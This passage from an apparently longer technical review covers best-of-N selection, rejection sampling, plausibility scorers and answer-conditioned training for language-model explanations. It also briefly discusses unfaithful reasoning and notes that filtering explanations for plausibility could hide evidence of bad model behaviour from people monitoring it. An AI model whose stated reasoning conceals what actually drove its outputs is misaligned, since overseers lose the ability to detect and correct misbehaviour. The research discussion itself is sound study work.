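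To fix this, Rho and Lee raise the threshold with the number of draws. They set it so that the best of N responses to a hard prompt passes no more often than a single response passes a threshold of zero. The threshold was 0.26 for four draws and 0.75 for 32. They also split the draws into two batches of 16, stopping after the first if its best review passed. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 and lowered average quality only from 0.486 to 0.466. When nothing passes, the system can decline to answer, which plain best-of-N never does.

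In that experiment, quality kept rising with N. It can also fall, because selecting harder on an imperfect score eventually favours explanations that the score overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Suppose we add a kind E to the example, a fluent argument with a hidden error. The generator writes E once in a thousand draws, A's share shrinks by the same amount, and the scorer gives E 0.99. If C and D both count as good, the chance that best-of-N returns a good explanation is 10% with one draw, 41% with five and 95% with 44. It then falls to 37% with 1,000 draws and almost zero with 10,000, even though the score of the returned explanation keeps rising.

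Trying to find D with a threshold of 0.95 would now fail in the same way. The filter would accept something after about 900 draws, and 91% of what it accepted would be E. Reweighting and exact rejection are hardly affected, since they only raise E's share from 0.1% to 0.2%. The strict rules are the most sensitive, for better or worse, to whether the scorer's top scores are right.

Iyengar proved more generally that, as N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the share of good candidates among those with the very highest scores. A scorer can be accurate on average and still give its highest scores to bad candidates. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several scorers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a judge.

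More often, best-of-N levels off. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) examined one mathematics question that a small Qwen model answered correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-N improved on this but stayed below 80% even for large N, because the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped. On about 175 of the 500 questions tested, the highest-scoring of 64 draws was right between 10% and 90% of the time, so the result depended heavily on luck.

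Their remedy combines best-of-N with voting. It takes many small random subsets of the N responses, finds the top-scoring response in each, and returns the final answer that wins most often. This requires no extra generation, and it beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 test settings. It helps when the right answer wins most often but not always. It doesn't help on a question where the scorer gives a particular wrong answer the highest scores. For explanations, the vote would have to count kinds of explanation rather than exact wordings.

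### Limiting the departure from the generator

One defence against over-optimisation is to limit how far selection can move the output away from what the generator normally writes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses how such a limit interacts with the scorer's errors. The paper's own reason for the limit is that an ideal output too far from the generator's would require responses the generator can't realistically produce. It calls the limit "coverage", but this is unrelated to the chance that N draws contain a good explanation.

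The limit is a number β. A response's probability after selection, divided by its probability under the generator, must average no more than β over the selected responses. With β = 1, selection cannot change the probabilities. A filter that accepts a share s of all draws multiplies the probability of each response it accepts by 1/s, so it needs a β of at least 1/s, which is also the average number of draws per acceptance. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 needs a β of at least 10 and takes 10 draws per acceptance on average. For a threshold of 0.95, both numbers are 10,000.

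Mukherjee and colleagues then compare the share of good responses in the best output that the limit allows with the share that an imperfect scorer achieves. The shortfall behaves differently in three regimes:

- **Tight limit.** The shortfall grows roughly with the square root of β. Loosening the limit creates room for improvement, and a perfect scorer would use that room better than the real one does.
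- **Intermediate limit.** The shortfall can shrink as β grows, but only if the scorer is better than chance and strict, accepting fewer draws than the generator produces good ones.
- **Loose limit.** The shortfall stays constant, at (1 − p) × (1 − (p/s)(τ − f)).

The difference τ − f in the last formula is called Youden's index. It is 0 for a scorer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The formula simplifies to 1 − a/s, which is the gap between perfect success and the precision ceiling. For the filter above with a false acceptance rate of 1%, the gap is 52%, because the ceiling is 48%. The formula therefore gives the same limit as Iyengar's, although the two papers derived it in different ways.

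A plain filter accepts only responses that pass, so it breaks a tight limit. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a version of rejection sampling that stays within the limit by sometimes accepting a failing response. It also needs fewer draws when the limit is tight. Best-of-N can stay within a tight limit only if N is small. They conclude that rejection sampling suits tight limits and best-of-N suits loose ones. Results with two Qwen3 models followed the predicted curves. For the smaller model under a loose limit, sampling took about eight draws per accepted response with an imperfect scorer and about six with a perfect one, because the imperfect scorer was stricter. The analysis treats every response as either good or bad, and in mathematics it counts any solution with the right final answer as good, whatever the reasoning.

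### Two experiments close to the proposal

Two studies from 2025 each cover part of Becker and Soatto's untested suggestion. One had language models carry out the accept step themselves, and the other trained a filter to remove low-quality explanations.

Xiao and colleagues asked models to simulate a biased coin. For example, they told Llama-3.1-70B that the probability of a 1 was 0.3 and asked for one flip. They did this 100 times for each of 101 probabilities between 0 and 1. The share of 1s differed from the stated probability by about 0.20 on average, although the model was good at recognising whether a set of flips matched a given probability.

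In the paper's alternative, verbalized rejection sampling, an ordinary program flips a fair coin. The model reads descriptions of the target coin and the fair coin, along with the result of the flip, and accepts or rejects the flip. The program repeats this until the model has accepted 100 flips. The average miss fell to about 0.06. The paper's measure of bias, the sum of the misses over all 101 probabilities, fell from 19.81 to 6.08. Bias also fell for the three other models tested.

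This is surprising, because deciding whether to accept a flip is itself the kind of random choice the model makes badly. Part of the improvement came from the prompt. When the researchers used the rejection prompt but always proposed a 1, which removed the outside randomness, the bias score was 11.86. They attribute most of the rest to the algorithm. The models improved without calculating correctly. Llama usually left M out of the acceptance probability, and when the prompt told it to include M, the full method got slightly worse, at 7.36.

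Xiao and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from a faulty accept step. If every acceptance probability is within c of its correct value, the distribution of accepted draws differs from the target by at most

Mc / (1 − Mc),

where the difference is the total probability that ends up in the wrong place. They proved it for coins, but the same steps work for any number of outcomes. For exact rejection in the example with kinds A to D, 1/0.45 takes the place of M, so errors of up to 0.05 in the scores could misplace at most 12.5% of the probability. For a filter that needs 10,000 draws per acceptance, the bound is useful only if the errors are below 0.00005. As with false acceptances, the rarer the explanations one wants, the more accurate the scorer has to be.

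The coin experiment tests whether a model can carry out an accept step when the target is known exactly, but nobody knows the target for explanations. Becker and Soatto's version would also require less of the model, since the model would supply only a score and ordinary software could draw the random number.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes REX, a filter that learns to judge the quality of explanations from good and bad examples. REX scores each new explanation and, if the score is below a threshold, withholds both the explanation and the prediction. It then leaves the decision to a person, without sampling another explanation. The explanations are lists of numbers rather than text written by a model. A standard algorithm computes the numbers, which indicate how much each input raised or lowered a prediction.

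In the test with real users, a model predicted the chance that a football shot would score. Football followers saw a diagram of the players' positions, the prediction, and arrows showing the influence of factors such as the distance to the goal. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations. REX separated high-rated from low-rated explanations with an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it scored a high-rated explanation above a low-rated one 64% of the time. The best alternative, a method built to imitate human ratings, achieved 0.53, and the prediction model's own confidence achieved 0.46, no better than chance. On five other datasets, where fixed rules replaced human raters, REX achieved between 0.67 and 0.99.

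A score with an AUROC of 0.64 is a weak filter. If the scores of good and bad explanations followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that kept half of the good ones would also keep about 31% of the bad ones. This would raise the share of good explanations from 50% to 62%, or from 1% to 1.6%.

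## How well plausibility scores tell good explanations from bad

How well reweighting and filtering work depends on how often the plausibility score is right. A proper test needs explanations that the generator wrote in its usual way and that someone has checked, including good and bad explanations of the same answer. In most studies, researchers instead have a model defend both a right and a wrong answer to each question, treat the defence of the right answer as the better explanation, and check whether it scores higher.

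### Asking a model whether an explanation is correct

The scorer that takes the least compute is a language model answering a true-or-false question, as in Becker and Soatto's entailment prompt. They tried this prompt on explanations that GPT-3.5-Turbo had been asked to write for right and wrong TruthfulQA answers. The generator's own probability had barely separated the two groups. The entailment score did better at the low end, where the explanations for wrong answers had a distinct tail, so a low score was a useful warning. A high score was weaker evidence, and Becker and Soatto concede that the prompt sometimes fails to tell sound explanations from unsound ones. They show the result as a plot, without error rates.

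They also tried two other prompts: "Is this the most likely explanation?" and "Does the explanation completely describe the question?" Neither separated the two groups. However, they tested these prompts on MMLU and the entailment prompt on TruthfulQA, so the difference in results may come from the datasets. The wording could also matter, because a model can't easily judge whether an explanation is the most likely one without seeing the alternatives, and a good explanation doesn't need to describe the question.

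Explanations may also be unusually easy to score when the model is told which answer to defend. If it would normally reject that answer, it may produce an argument that it also rates as implausible. In actual use, the scorer has to detect bad arguments that the model writes without such instructions, and the model is more likely to rate those as plausible. This is an inference, but it would explain why the entailment weights slightly lowered AUROC on TruthfulQA in the ablation, even though the score had identified a tail of bad explanations on the same questions.

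### Learning from human ratings

A scorer can also learn from people. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had the original GPT-3 explain answers to CommonsenseQA questions and to problems from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. In one SNLI problem, GPT-3 had to explain why a dog carrying an object in the snow can't be asleep in its dog house. It wrote that a dog cannot carry something while asleep.

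The researchers collected five explanations per problem and asked three people whether each one was acceptable. This gave them about 6,200 rated explanations per task, and they used most of these to train a classifier to predict the ratings. The table shows how often the explanation chosen from the five was acceptable to all three raters.

| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
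|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Highest generator probability | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Classifier that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Classifier that also saw the problem and answer | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The generator and the classifier both received the correct answer, so these figures concern only the explanations. The bottom row measures coverage, which is rarely measured for explanations. For almost half of the SNLI problems, none of the five explanations was accepted by all three raters.

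The classifier achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over a random choice. It did this only when given the problem as well as the explanation, but a version given only the explanation still did well, so some of what makes an explanation acceptable to people must be detectable from its text alone. Generator probability also worked much better here than in the comparisons described earlier. One reason may be that the highest-probability explanation was nearly always the one produced by taking the most probable token at each step, and raters liked the other four, which were random samples, less.

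Human ratings are an unreliable standard, however. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.34 for CommonsenseQA and 0.39 for SNLI. In a separate part of the study, raters judged specific qualities of the explanations. Acceptability had a rank correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the answer, 0.17 with factual accuracy and 0.05 with new information. A classifier trained on such ratings learns to give grammar at least as much weight as factual accuracy.

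*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) compared a larger version of this classifier with newer scorers on 1,560 explanations from 13 small models. The explanations covered sentence pairs, fact-checking and errors in news summaries. Three people rated how well each explanation justified the answer. The classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings. The best of three scorers built on Llama models, which write an analysis before giving a rating, reached 0.39.

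A correlation of 0.48 is moderate. If the scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, the classifier would agree with the raters about which of two explanations is better roughly two times in three. The study's task was also easier than filtering in practice. People rated only explanations from cases where the model had predicted the right answer, and the classifier was always given that answer, which someone filtering explanations to find the right answer wouldn't have.

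The classifier also seems to give higher scores to explanations whose style resembles its training data. One model was trained on human-written explanations based on SNLI, which was also the source of some of the classifier's training data. Another was trained on GPT-3's explanations of fact-checks. People rated the two models' explanations about equally, at 0.68 and 0.65, but the classifier gave them average scores of 0.52 and 0.31.

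### Scoring by explanatory virtues

Philosophers who defend inference to the best explanation usually list the virtues of a good explanation, such as simplicity and coherence. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) developed numerical measures of several of these virtues in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. Their method, IBE-Eval, applies to questions that offer two possible causes or effects of an event. A language model writes an explanation for each option as a series of if-then steps, and IBE-Eval picks the option whose explanation scores better.

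| Feature | How IBE-Eval measures it | Accuracy of picking the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the steps | 51–55% |
| Proof depth | Number of steps the derivation needs (fewer is better) | 53–67% |
| Concept drift | Number of nouns that don't appear in the question or answer (fewer is better) | 57–67% |
| Coherence | How strongly each "if" part supports its "then" part, according to a trained model | 56–66% |
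| Uncertainty | Amount of hedging, such as "probably" or "might" (less is better) | 56–70% |
| All combined | Weighted sum, with weights learned from solved examples | 70–77% |

The ranges cover two question sets and three generators, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy means picking the explanation for the correct answer, so the test doesn't establish that the explanation itself was sound. Dalal and colleagues also judged for themselves which explanations were better, and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the scores and their judgments.

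Logical consistency was almost useless for telling good explanations from bad, which is the most surprising result. The models produced valid derivations about equally often for right and wrong answers, because they added whatever premises the conclusion needed. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that IBE-Eval doesn't check premises against facts, so a neat argument from a false premise can score well.

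Hedging was the best single predictor overall. The models used more cautious language when arguing for the weaker option, perhaps because they would not have chosen it themselves. If so, hedging mainly indicates which answer the model would choose, and it would be misleading on questions where that answer is wrong. Instructing the generator to write confidently would also easily remove the signal.

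### Combining plausibility with prediction

The scores so far depend only on how an explanation reads. Imitative generalisation, a proposal from AI safety research, adds a test of whether the explanation predicts anything. It is meant to supervise models that have learned more from data than any person could. People can't check such a model's answers directly, but they may be able to judge an explanation of the data and use it to make predictions.

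Let z be an explanation, and let each case in the data consist of a description x and a known outcome y. The score of z is

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the cases. Prior(z) is how plausible people find the explanation before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts the explanation would give to the actual outcome. People can't rate millions of explanations and cases, so the proposal has models learn to imitate their judgments. A computer then searches for the z with the highest score, and people, or models imitating them, use that z to judge new cases.

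Suppose every husky in a collection of dog photographs stands on snow. The explanations "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white" fit the collection equally well, but only the first would work for a husky on grass. Since the data can't separate the two, we have to use the human prior, and people find the rule about white pixels absurd.

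With enough data, predictive accuracy can also outweigh a mistaken prior. Suppose people find one explanation ten times as plausible as its rival, but they give each actual outcome a probability of 0.8 using the first explanation and 0.9 using the rival. Each case multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 0.9/0.8, so the rival becomes the more probable of the two after 20 cases.

One objection is that people are poor at judging the prior plausibility of even simple claims. Defenders answer that science has the same difficulty and makes progress mostly by collecting data, and that AI systems could help people make better judgments. A harder problem is that the best explanation of a large body of data may be too long to read or impossible to put into words. Supporters of the proposal describe it as a research idea, not a finished algorithm.

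Becker and Soatto describe a similar ideal in an appendix, in which an explanation strongly supports one answer without making the model worse at questions it has already answered. "The answer is always (a)" fails this test because it gives wrong answers to other questions. Rechecking every earlier question for each new explanation would take too much computation, so they use plausibility as a substitute. They hypothesise that a plausible explanation would do little harm to the model's other answers. Imitative generalisation scores an explanation on both its plausibility and its fit to the data, whereas the entailment prompt uses a judgment of plausibility in place of the data.

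### Knowledge from outside the question

A good explanation often needs facts that the question doesn't entail. A model that applied the entailment prompt literally would reject such explanations and accept one that merely repeated the question.

This risk follows from the meaning of entailment, and Becker and Soatto did not test for it. Their ablation suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo interpreted the prompt more loosely, because the entailment weights helped on the medical exam questions, which depend heavily on outside knowledge. A model that interpreted "premise" and "hypothesis" more strictly might behave differently, so it is worth testing for this risk whenever the scorer changes.

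IBE-Eval explicitly penalizes an explanation for every noun that appears in neither the question nor the answer, whether the noun names an irrelevant object or the missing cause. The penalty helped on everyday questions, where the models added more concepts when justifying wrong answers. It could do harm in a field where the right explanation usually names something unfamiliar, such as a gene or a legal precedent.

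### When the generator and scorer share a mistake

When the same model writes and scores explanations, its scores can be least reliable where the model is already wrong. If it has learned something false, it can write an explanation based on that error and then score it highly for the same reason. It may also give a correct explanation a low score because the explanation contradicts what it learned.

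Filtering multiplies the odds that an explanation is good by τ/f, where τ is the share of good explanations that the filter keeps and f is the share of bad ones that it keeps. Suppose that 10% of the explanations are good, and that the scorer keeps 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The odds double, and the share of good explanations rises to 18%. On a question where the scorer makes the same mistake as the generator, it might still keep 60% of the good explanations but 90% of the bad ones. The odds then shrink by a third, and the share falls to 7%. A scorer can therefore look useful in a test that averages over many questions even though it lowers the share of good explanations on some of them.

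There is little direct evidence of shared mistakes when models judge explanations. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 judged its own explanations poorly. When shown its defences of two possible answers, it picked the defence of the right answer 59% of the time on one question set and 43% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. But it did little better with explanations from the Llama models, at 47–63%, so it may simply have been a weak judge. Results on final answers point more clearly to shared mistakes. In Iyengar's tests, described earlier, different models failed on many of the same problems, and different judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. Using a second model as the scorer would therefore remove only some of the shared errors.

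There is also some evidence that a model can argue well for an answer it wouldn't give. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could competitively explain correct answers to questions it had got wrong. People judged those explanations, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-3 itself would have rated them highly.

### How persuasive writing moves the ratings

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments written by a model change how plausible an answer seems. They took 100 everyday questions, half from Social IQA and half from CommonsenseQA. For each question, they used the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many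 people share one.

Raters scored each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each of these three conditions, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Seventeen models gave another 13,600 ratings, including some without arguments. The table shows how the average rating with arguments differed from the average without them.

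| Raters and questions | Right answer, argument for | Wrong answer, argument for | Right answer, argument against | Wrong answer, argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social IQA | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | +0.45 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| OpenAI models, Social IQA | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
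| Other models, Social IQA | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones, partly because right answers already had high ratings and little room to rise. But people's ratings of right answers fell after a supporting argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful.

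When each answer came with an argument in its favour, the average gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank by 36–49%, depending on the raters and the questions. For example, when people rated CommonsenseQA answers, the gap fell from 1.94 points to 1.05. Right answers still had higher ratings on average. Longer arguments had little more effect than short ones.

When people saw both arguments, they still rated right answers lower than in the original ratings, by 0.75 points on Social IQA and 0.65 on CommonsenseQA. Their ratings of wrong answers hardly changed on Social IQA and fell by 0.17 on CommonsenseQA.

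OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than the others to opposing arguments. Palta and colleagues suspect that these models favour text by GPT-4o, which is also from OpenAI. This would be a form of shared error, but the study can't confirm it because GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. All 17 raters are now old models, and newer ones might be less affected by such arguments.

The raters judged answers, not explanations, so the study doesn't directly test plausibility scores. It is more relevant to another part of Becker and Soatto's method, where the model reads an explanation as an argument and then assigns a probability to each answer. A persuasive but wrong explanation can therefore both get a large weight and shift the answer probabilities in the wrong direction.

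### Plausible explanations that are not faithful

A plausibility score depends only on the text and the question. If two models write the same explanation, but only one of them reached its answer that way, both explanations get the same score. A better scorer can't change this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

The football example from Agarwal and colleagues shows that a plausible explanation can be very unfaithful. The model labeled the sentence about David Silva implausible when "implausible" was option (B). When "plausible" was option (B), it labeled the sentence plausible and explained that throw-ins are common in football. The order of the options apparently determined the answer, but neither explanation mentioned it. A faithful explanation would have cited the model's tendency to choose option (B). Most readers would consider that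 a terrible reason, and a plausibility filter would probably discard it.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the model. Agarwal and colleagues describe tests in which researchers change the question, cut the model's reasoning short, or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same no matter how they change the reasoning, the model probably didn't rely on it.

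*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model may predict what someone will choose and give a convincing reason without having identified the actual cause. Before crediting a model with explaining a decision, Wang says, researchers should rule out weaker alternatives, including a system whose explanations were selected because a judge found them plausible, which is what a plausibility filter produces. Wang suggests tests such as hiding or swapping the person's choice and checking whether the explanation still matches what drove the decision. People have the same weakness, and Wang cites experiments in which they gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched.

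Models that reason at length before answering still have this problem. Wang cites recent evidence that they often leave out factors that influenced them, and that they sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of their reasoning. The results from Mayne and colleagues described earlier are more encouraging, since explanations from 18 recent models usually helped predict the models' other answers.

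How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on its use. A student who wants to know why x = 5 needs a correct explanation and can ignore how the model reached the answer. A company that reads a model's reasoning to detect bad behaviour needs a faithful explanation, and filtering for plausibility could hide evidence of that behaviour.

### What a filter lets through and what it throws away

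Convincing but wrong explanations are the more familiar danger, and Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a mild version of it. When their classifier chose a different explanation from the one GPT-3 produced by always taking the most probable token, people rated the classifier's choice as more acceptable, more informative and more supportive of the answer, but on CommonsenseQA they also rated it as less factually accurate. The classifier was trained to favor acceptable explanations, and acceptability is only weakly related to factual accuracy.

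Filters can also discard explanations that are correct but unusual. An explanation may get a low score because it introduces new concepts, includes honest statements of uncertainty, or uses a style missing from the scorer's training data. In the example with kinds A to D, if the complete argument, D, were unfamiliar to the scorer and got 0.5 instead of 0.98, a threshold of 0.8 would reject every D, however many draws the developer took. Reweighting would keep D but leave its share at about one in ten thousand, where it started.

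False rejections are harder to notice, because a reader may eventually find the error in an accepted explanation, but nobody reads the rejected ones. A developer can check a random sample of the rejected explanations, although a small sample proves little. Suppose a filter keeps 1% of all draws, and an expert finds nothing good in a random sample of 100 rejected explanations. By the same reasoning as for a failed sample, up to 3% of the rejected explanations could still be good. The filter might then discard three good explanations for every one it accepts.

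### Checks that make different mistakes

A weak score can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to the generator's. Suppose again that 10% of explanations are good and that a scorer keeps 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If it is no more likely to accept the generator's most common mistakes than other mistakes, the share of good explanations rises to 18% on every such question. Adding a second scorer with the same error rates, but errors unrelated to the first's, would raise the share to 31%, while adding one that always gave the same results as the first would leave it at 18%. Adding a scorer that fails in a different way can help more than adding another of the same kind.

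Running a program is one such check. If an explanation claims that a calculation gives a certain result, a computer can do the calculation, and its answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation is. The check confirms only the parts of an explanation that someone can turn into code.

Proof checking can cover a whole argument if it is written in a formal language. In IBE-Eval, GPT-3.5 translated explanations from ordinary prose into logic, so it could introduce mistakes before the logic program checked anything. The program also accepted whatever premises the explanation supplied. A valid proof is strong evidence only when people already accept its premises and the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

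Predicting held-out cases, which played no part in producing the explanation, is the option most likely to work outside mathematics and programming. The outcomes come from the world, so neither the generator nor the scorer can influence them. The cases must differ in ways that separate the competing explanations, since more photographs of huskies on snow would not expose the rule about white pixels. The explanation must also predict something beyond the answer it was written for. A diagnosis might predict the result of a test that has not yet been run. A legal argument might imply how courts decided similar cases, although a model may remember those decisions from its training data.

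## Making good explanations more likely to be generated

However accurate a scorer is, it can only choose among explanations the generator has written. Developers can also change what the generator writes by giving it a hint or the right answer, steering it while it writes, or training it.

Some of these methods, like reweighting, only multiply the probabilities that the generator already assigns. They can make a rare explanation common, but they can't produce one whose probability is effectively zero. To produce such an explanation, a method needs outside information, such as a hint, a known answer or text by another model.

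### Sampling ideas before solutions

Repeated sampling relies on chance differences in wording to produce different arguments. Sampling ideas first is more deliberate. One model, the concept generator, lists ideas that might help with a problem, such as a theorem or a substitution, without solving it. A second model, the answer generator, then writes full solutions, using a prompt for each that includes one of these ideas as a possible hint.

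In the example with kinds A to D, 128 ordinary draws have a 1.3% chance of producing the complete argument, D. Suppose we instead divide the 128 draws among ten hints, nine of which are useless and one of which raises D's probability to 0.05. The 13 draws with the useful hint then have a 49% chance of producing at least one D.

An earlier version of this method, GuidedSampling (Handa and colleagues, 2026), had seemed to beat repeated sampling. Labiad and colleagues found that most of its advantage came from a weak comparison. Handa and colleagues had used a top-p cutoff of 0.5 for repeated sampling, which removes many alternatives. When Labiad and colleagues raised the cutoff to 0.95 and the temperature to 1.0 for both methods, GuidedSampling did slightly worse than repeated sampling in 24 of 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500. It also produced only one or two ideas per problem, which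 left little to explore.

Their own version asks for up to ten specific ideas in one list. They also trained the concept generator, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (7B), by reinforcement learning. For each training problem, it wrote eight lists, and a fixed 32B Qwen2.5 model made 128 attempts with the hints from each list. The reward that worked best was the success rate of the list's most useful hint.

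The test used the 1,000 problems from the re-draw experiment described earlier. The table shows the 32B model's results with different hints.

| Hints given to the 32B model | Problems solved in 128 draws | Single draws that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 0.23% |
| Ten general tips, such as working backwards | 22.6% | 0.32% |
| From the untrained 7B model | 28.9% | 0.77% |
| From the 32B model itself | 33.8% | 0.82% |
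| From the trained 7B model | 39.2% | 2.18% |

The content of the hints mattered, since the 32B model solved only 23.9% of problems when Labiad and colleagues gave each one the trained hints for a different problem. The model also solved more problems when the 128 draws were split among ten hints (39.8%) than when they all used a single trained hint (22.7%), although the success rate of a single draw hardly changed.

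One problem is to count the ways to give 25 identical balls to five jugglers, with at most seven balls each. The untrained model's hint was to expand the generating function with the multinomial theorem. The trained model's hint gave the function for one juggler, 1 + x + … + x⁷, and the instruction to raise it to the fifth power. Its hints therefore contain part of the solution, but they rarely contain the final answer, which a judge model found in 0.44% of them.

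The trained concept generator also helped Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different developer that it had never been paired with, which went from 26.2% to 34.3% on the same problems. On a separate olympiad-level set, the gain was small, from 12.5% to 14.0%, and single samples were correct slightly less often with hints than without.

The method adds very little compute to sampling, since writing the list takes less than a quarter of the compute needed to write one solution. Training takes a lot of compute, because every list needs 128 attempts and 128 judgments before the concept generator can learn from it. Bad hints also use up draws. If p is the success probability without a hint and p_j the probability with hint j, splitting the draws evenly among the hints helps only if the average of −log(1 − p_j) is higher than −log(1 − p).

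A hint can help the generator produce arguments in its blind spots, because its probabilities depend on the prompt. An argument with no realistic chance of appearing after the bare question may be easy to write once the prompt names the key idea. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened, since fresh draws without hints also solved 19% of the problems. A stronger test would check whether the problems solved with hints stay unsolved in many thousands of draws without them. The concept generator has blind spots too, so the method still misses ideas that neither model would produce.

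Both these results and the training reward are based on final answers. A hint that led to a right answer through bad reasoning therefore received the same reward as one that led to a sound argument.

### Starting from the answer

If the right answer is known, as it is for most training questions, we can ask for explanations that lead to it. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of explanations e for a question q, given the answer a:

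P(e | q, a) = P(a | q, e) × P(e | q) / P(a | q).

Statisticians call this the posterior distribution. It has the same form as reweighting, but uses P(a | q, e), the probability that the model gives answer a after explanation e, in place of the plausibility score.

This score is a poor test of quality. Suppose, as before, that the right option has a probability of 0.5 after an A, 0.7 after a B, 0.9 after a C and 1 after a D. Knowing the answer then lowers the share of A from 60% to 50%, and raises the share of C from 10% to 15% and that of D from one in 10,000 to one in 6,000. The weaker kinds remain common because they often lead to the right answer too.

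STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of Zelikman and colleagues (2022), was an early method of this type. The model writes an explanation and an answer for each training question, and the software keeps the explanations that end in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, the software gives it the right answer and prompts it to explain that answer, a step called rationalisation. The developer then trains the model on everything kept and repeats the process. If rationalisation also fails, STaR leaves the question out of the training data, so it gives too little weight to the hardest questions.

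To reduce this problem, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, proposed a method called TRICE. It works as follows:

1. Store one explanation for every training question, written by a model that may see the answer.
2. In each round, have the current model write a new explanation without seeing the answer.
3. If the new explanation ends in the right answer, replace the stored one with it. Otherwise, keep the old one.
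4. Train the model on the stored explanations that end in the right answer, and go back to step 2.

The stored explanations form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. If the model stayed fixed, their distribution would approach the posterior. The average wait for a replacement is 1/P(a | q) rounds, so a question that the model gets right once in a thousand tries keeps its old explanation for about a thousand rounds and still contributes to training during that time. On GSM8K, TRICE gave more accurate answers than both STaR and training on explanations written by people. TRICE counts any explanation that reaches the right answer as correct, so this result doesn't show that the explanations were better.

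A later method, from *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trains a second model to write explanations given the answer. The second model starts as a copy of the reasoning model. The reasoning model first writes explanations without a hint, and the second model learns to produce the ones that usually lead to right answers. The second model then writes new explanations with the answer as a hint, and the reasoning model learns from those. The weight on each new explanation has two factors, which are how often the reasoning model reaches a right answer after reading it, and how probable the explanation is for the reasoning model, which has no hint, relative to the second model.

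The comparison should penalise explanations that only make sense to someone who already knows the answer, but in practice the penalty is weak. The exact ratio is too erratic for texts of thousands of tokens, so Zhou and colleagues average it per token. Suppose an explanation of 1,000 tokens contains one step that is a million times less likely without the hint, while everything else is equally likely. The exact ratio is one in a million, but the averaged version is 0.986. Averaging therefore barely penalises an inspired step that the reasoning model would never have generated, or a sentence that simply announces the answer.

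Zhou and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics, programming and science questions with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. They also show that two common training methods, fine-tuning on a model's own correct samples and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, implicitly weight each question by the model's current accuracy on it. With plain fine-tuning on correct samples, a question the model gets right half the time supplies 50 times as many examples as one it gets right 1% of the time. Both methods therefore give the least weight to the questions for which good explanations are rarest.

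Sampling from the exact posterior can't reach explanations in the model's blind spots, because the formula multiplies by P(e | q), the probability that the model generates the explanation from the question alone. Putting the answer in the prompt changes the distribution being sampled, so the model can generate explanations it would otherwise miss. If the developer then trains the model on these explanations, it may learn to write similar ones without being shown the answer.

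### When the answer is wrong

The same prompt can also produce explanations for wrong answers. The formula divides by P(a | q), so if the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.01, conditioning on that answer makes an explanation that leads to it up to 100 times more probable. Nothing in the resulting explanation shows that the answer was unlikely before conditioning.

One question in *ZARA* (2023) asks which piece of furniture Danny was resting in for too long when he had a plane to catch. The right choice is "bed", but a model chose "couch" and gave an explanation in which each part is reasonable: a couch is an object made for humans to relax in.

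Answer-conditioned sampling is therefore safest for preparing training data when the answers are reliable. For a new question, nobody knows which answer to condition on. The model could explain every option, but another method would then have to choose between them, and the explanations for wrong options may be persuasive. In Becker and Soatto's test, confidence estimates got worse when the model gave its answer before the explanation. Even when the answer is right, an explanation written to fit it may be unrelated to how the model would have reached that answer.

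### Scoring explanations as the model writes them

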